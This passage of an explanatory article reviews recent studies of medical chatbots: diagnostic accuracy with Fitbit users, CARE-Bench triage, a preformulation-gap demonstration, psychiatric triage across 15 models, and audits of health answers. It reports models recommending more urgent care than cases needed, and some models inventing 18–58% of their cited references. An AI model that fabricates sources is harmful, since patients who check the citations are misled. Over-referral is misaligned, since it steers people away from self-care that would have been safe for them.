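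The result supports OpenAI's view that follow-up questions matter, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT now asks enough of them. Breda and colleagues write that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation, but their own basic version only approximates such a product.

Checking the diagnoses was harder than in Boston because the researchers had no medical records. Instead, they asked participants, either straight after the chat or two weeks later, what a healthcare provider had told them. Only 1,228 people, about 9%, gave a usable answer. Three family physicians checked 517 of these cases, and an LLM that the researchers had tested against the physicians' ratings scored the full set. By the LLM's scoring, 77.7% of SymptomAI's lists of five included the reported diagnosis.

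For each of the 517 conversations, two of the physicians also read the transcript, with SymptomAI's suggestions removed, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third physician ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list ranked first more than half the time, compared with the third expected by chance. When only one of SymptomAI and the physician had the right diagnosis, it was SymptomAI about two and a half times as often. But the physicians were working from an interview they had not conducted, whereas in a consultation they would have asked their own questions and seen the patient.

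Before any scoring, the researchers dropped conversations in which the participant had typed fewer than ten words and used Gemini to filter out those with too little information for a plausible diagnosis. In the Oxford study, such conversations stayed in and counted as failures. The 77.7% figure therefore excludes some people who told the chatbot too little. Some participants had seen a doctor before they opened the app, or had lived with their illness for years, and may have described their illness in a doctor's terms.

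Breda and colleagues describe the Oxford result as a fall in "top-3 accuracy" to 34.5% when a layperson relays the facts. They mistake people's own answers for the chatbot's score, as Salisbury did in the BMJ column. Comparing 34.5% with 77.7% therefore greatly overstates how far chatbots have improved. SymptomAI's researchers did not report which of the five suggestions people believed, or whether those people sought care soon enough.

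To check that Fitbit users weren't unusual, the researchers ran SymptomAI on reports from 1,509 members of a general survey panel and got 72.6%. The panel members had answered a questionnaire about a past illness that had already been diagnosed, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat. The result is reassuring about the range of people and illnesses, but the check didn't test SymptomAI in a real conversation.

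### Whether models know when to ask

CARE-Bench tests the step where SymptomAI's basic version fell short. Hua and colleagues took 500 cases from medical dialogues and online consultations and split most of them into stages. In one case, the patient first describes severe abdominal pain and frequent urination, then adds that a clinic found blood in her urine and that she nearly faints when she stands up. At each stage, a model should ask for missing information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care.

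The researchers tested eleven models on 269 such messages. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash Lite, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and HuatuoGPT-o1. They replied in free text, and GPT-5.5 sorted each reply into one of the four categories.

Without special instructions, the models chose the right action 33% to 52% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to between 46% and 64%. The paper's main measure, macro-F1, gives the four actions equal weight and counts both false alarms and missed cases. It ranged from 31 to 50 out of 100 without the instruction and from 47 to 63 with it.

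Averaged over the models, this is how often they chose each action when it was the right one:

| Right action | No instruction | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 19% | 34% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 55% | 45% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 48% | 73% |
| Urgent care | 73% | 76% |

When the models should have asked a question, they most often recommended an appointment instead. They were much better at spotting urgent cases. The instruction made them more likely to send people to a doctor, which helped people who needed one but worsened the advice for those who could safely stay at home.

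The models also erred in opposite directions. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed about 10% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 57% of cases where the right response was a question or self-care. Gemini Pro did so in only 15% of those cases but failed to recommend a professional in 64% of the cases that needed one. A single accuracy score would hide this difference.

The 19% figure for asking may understate the share of replies that contained a question, because a reply that gives advice and then ends with questions can count as advice. The researchers also limited replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, which could cut off questions at the end. They estimate that the limit may have affected 14% of replies without the instruction and 4% with it. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also scored the replies, but two human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with its categories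 95% and 85% of the time.

### Histories that emerge a little at a time

In their paper on the preformulation gap, Hua and colleagues looked more closely at the order in which chatbots ask questions and give advice. On 28 July 2026, they tested OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four cases written by physicians. Each case opened with a vague, misspelled message. In one, the patient was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. Over the next three messages, the patient reported thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis.

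In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 included at least three questions that bore on urgency, but the advice came first. A patient told to sip water and eat toast may close the chat before reaching the question about other medical conditions.

When told to ask questions first, the models opened none of their 12 replies with self-care advice. But the instruction did not ensure that they asked the right question. In a further test, another LLM played the patient and gave medical facts only when asked. Before the researchers' script revealed that the patient had skipped insulin, the patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. In another case, a patient with a sore calf had recently been on a long car ride, which raises the risk of a blood clot.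 The car ride came up in all six conversations.

As in the Oxford study, the models had the medical knowledge, since they all identified the danger once they were told about the skipped insulin. Their responses also depended on the patient's opening message. When a patient began with "chest hurt", all three models listed warning signs and asked questions, but they treated a sore leg as a pulled muscle. The Oxford participant with gallstones had similarly given Command R+ a harmless explanation by mentioning a takeaway.

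A 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". OpenAI's model misread this as drinking water and approved of small sips, so its reply missed the risk from alcohol. When given the instruction, the model advised him not to drink alcohol.

The study used four cases, with one run for each model and condition, so it can't show how often any of this happens. The researchers present it only as a demonstration. It shares a lead author with CARE-Bench, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

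### Psychiatric emergencies

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on messages that contained every fact needed to judge the urgency of a case, so the chatbots didn't need to ask questions. The researchers wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of GPT-5.4 and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a message from the patient or someone close to them. The messages had a median length of 564 words, and few people in a crisis would write anything so complete.

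The 15 models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro; Grok-3 and Grok-4; DeepSeek-V3.2; Llama 4 Maverick; Mistral Large 2512; and Qwen3-235B. Each had to choose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment.

The models under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (uncertainty range 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The explanations often described the person as getting much worse, but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as reassuring. The models rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases, as they did in nearly all the other responses.

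Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too cautious, recommending more urgent care than the case required. The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only about 20% right. Clinicians disagreed more about intermediate cases, so some of those errors may be matters of opinion.

The rate was far lower than ChatGPT Health's in the Mount Sinai test, which used a very similar scale. The two results are compatible because the illnesses differed and the researchers tested the underlying models rather than a consumer product. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, which under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies among Mount Sinai's own cases. The rate evidently depends on the product as well as the cases.

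The study is also relevant to the objection that the Oxford models were out of date. The researchers compared an older version with a newer one in four families of models. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for Gemini Pro and by 7 for Grok, but fell by 5 for Claude Sonnet and by 3 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Recognition of emergencies had little room to improve and changed by at most 7 points, or two of the 28 emergency cases. The mixed results on overall accuracy are a reason not to assume that a newer model gives better advice.

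A fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for the research. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

### Questions that invite a bad answer

The BMJ Open audit, which found fault with half of chatbots' answers, is less relevant to newer models than its April 2026 publication date suggests. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025, only a few months after the Oxford experiment. BMJ Group lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok, without version numbers.

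Each chatbot answered 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. About four in five of the highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. They refused to answer only twice.

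The researchers acknowledge that their leading questions may have exaggerated the problem. Their audit tested how well chatbots resist misleading questions, whereas participants in the Oxford study were trying to find out what was wrong, and a chatbot could do well at one task and badly at the other.

Chatbots gave problematic answers less often when the questions came from patients. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o. Depending on the model, 22% to 43% of answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe. The two studies used different criteria, so the questions don't account for all of the difference.

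Small studies of newer chatbots have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots with 11 questions each about a wrist injury. The researchers found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of the 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but nothing potentially harmful. They found no inaccurate or misleading statements in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, though 11 questions are too few to rank the products.

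The rosacea study found that newer models still invent sources. Between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were made up, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Patients who follow ECRI's advice to check what a chatbot says may therefore find that the article it cites doesn't exist.

### Different measurements and a missing comparison

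Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what the researchers gave the chatbot and what they counted:

| Study | Who described the problem | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford study | People acting out a vignette | The person's own answers |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Patients with an appointment, watched by a physician | The chatbot's list of diagnoses |
| Breda and colleagues | Fitbit users with their own symptoms | The chatbot's list of diagnoses |
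| CARE-Bench | Researchers, using rewritten consultations | The action the chatbot advised |
| Preformulation paper | Scripted or simulated patients | The order of questions and advice |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | An LLM, with every fact included | The urgency the chatbot advised |
| BMJ Open audit | Researchers, often with leading questions | The accuracy of the answer |

The later research mostly supports the Oxford researchers' explanation of what went wrong on the chatbot's side of the conversation. Models still often give advice before they have enough information, and they do better when someone makes them ask questions. But in the two Google studies, ordinary people gave a chatbot designed to interview them enough information for a good list of diagnoses, which suggests that the Oxford result may not be a fixed limit.

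Only the Oxford researchers scored people's own decisions, so the later studies cannot show whether people are now better at picking the right condition from a chatbot's list or at recognising that they need an ambulance.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to use either a current public chatbot or an ordinary web search. In the Boston study, every patient used AMIE. Breda and colleagues did assign people at random, but all five groups used a chatbot. With almost 14,000 participants, they could have added a sixth group that searched the web as usual, and asked everyone what they thought was wrong and what they planned to do about it.
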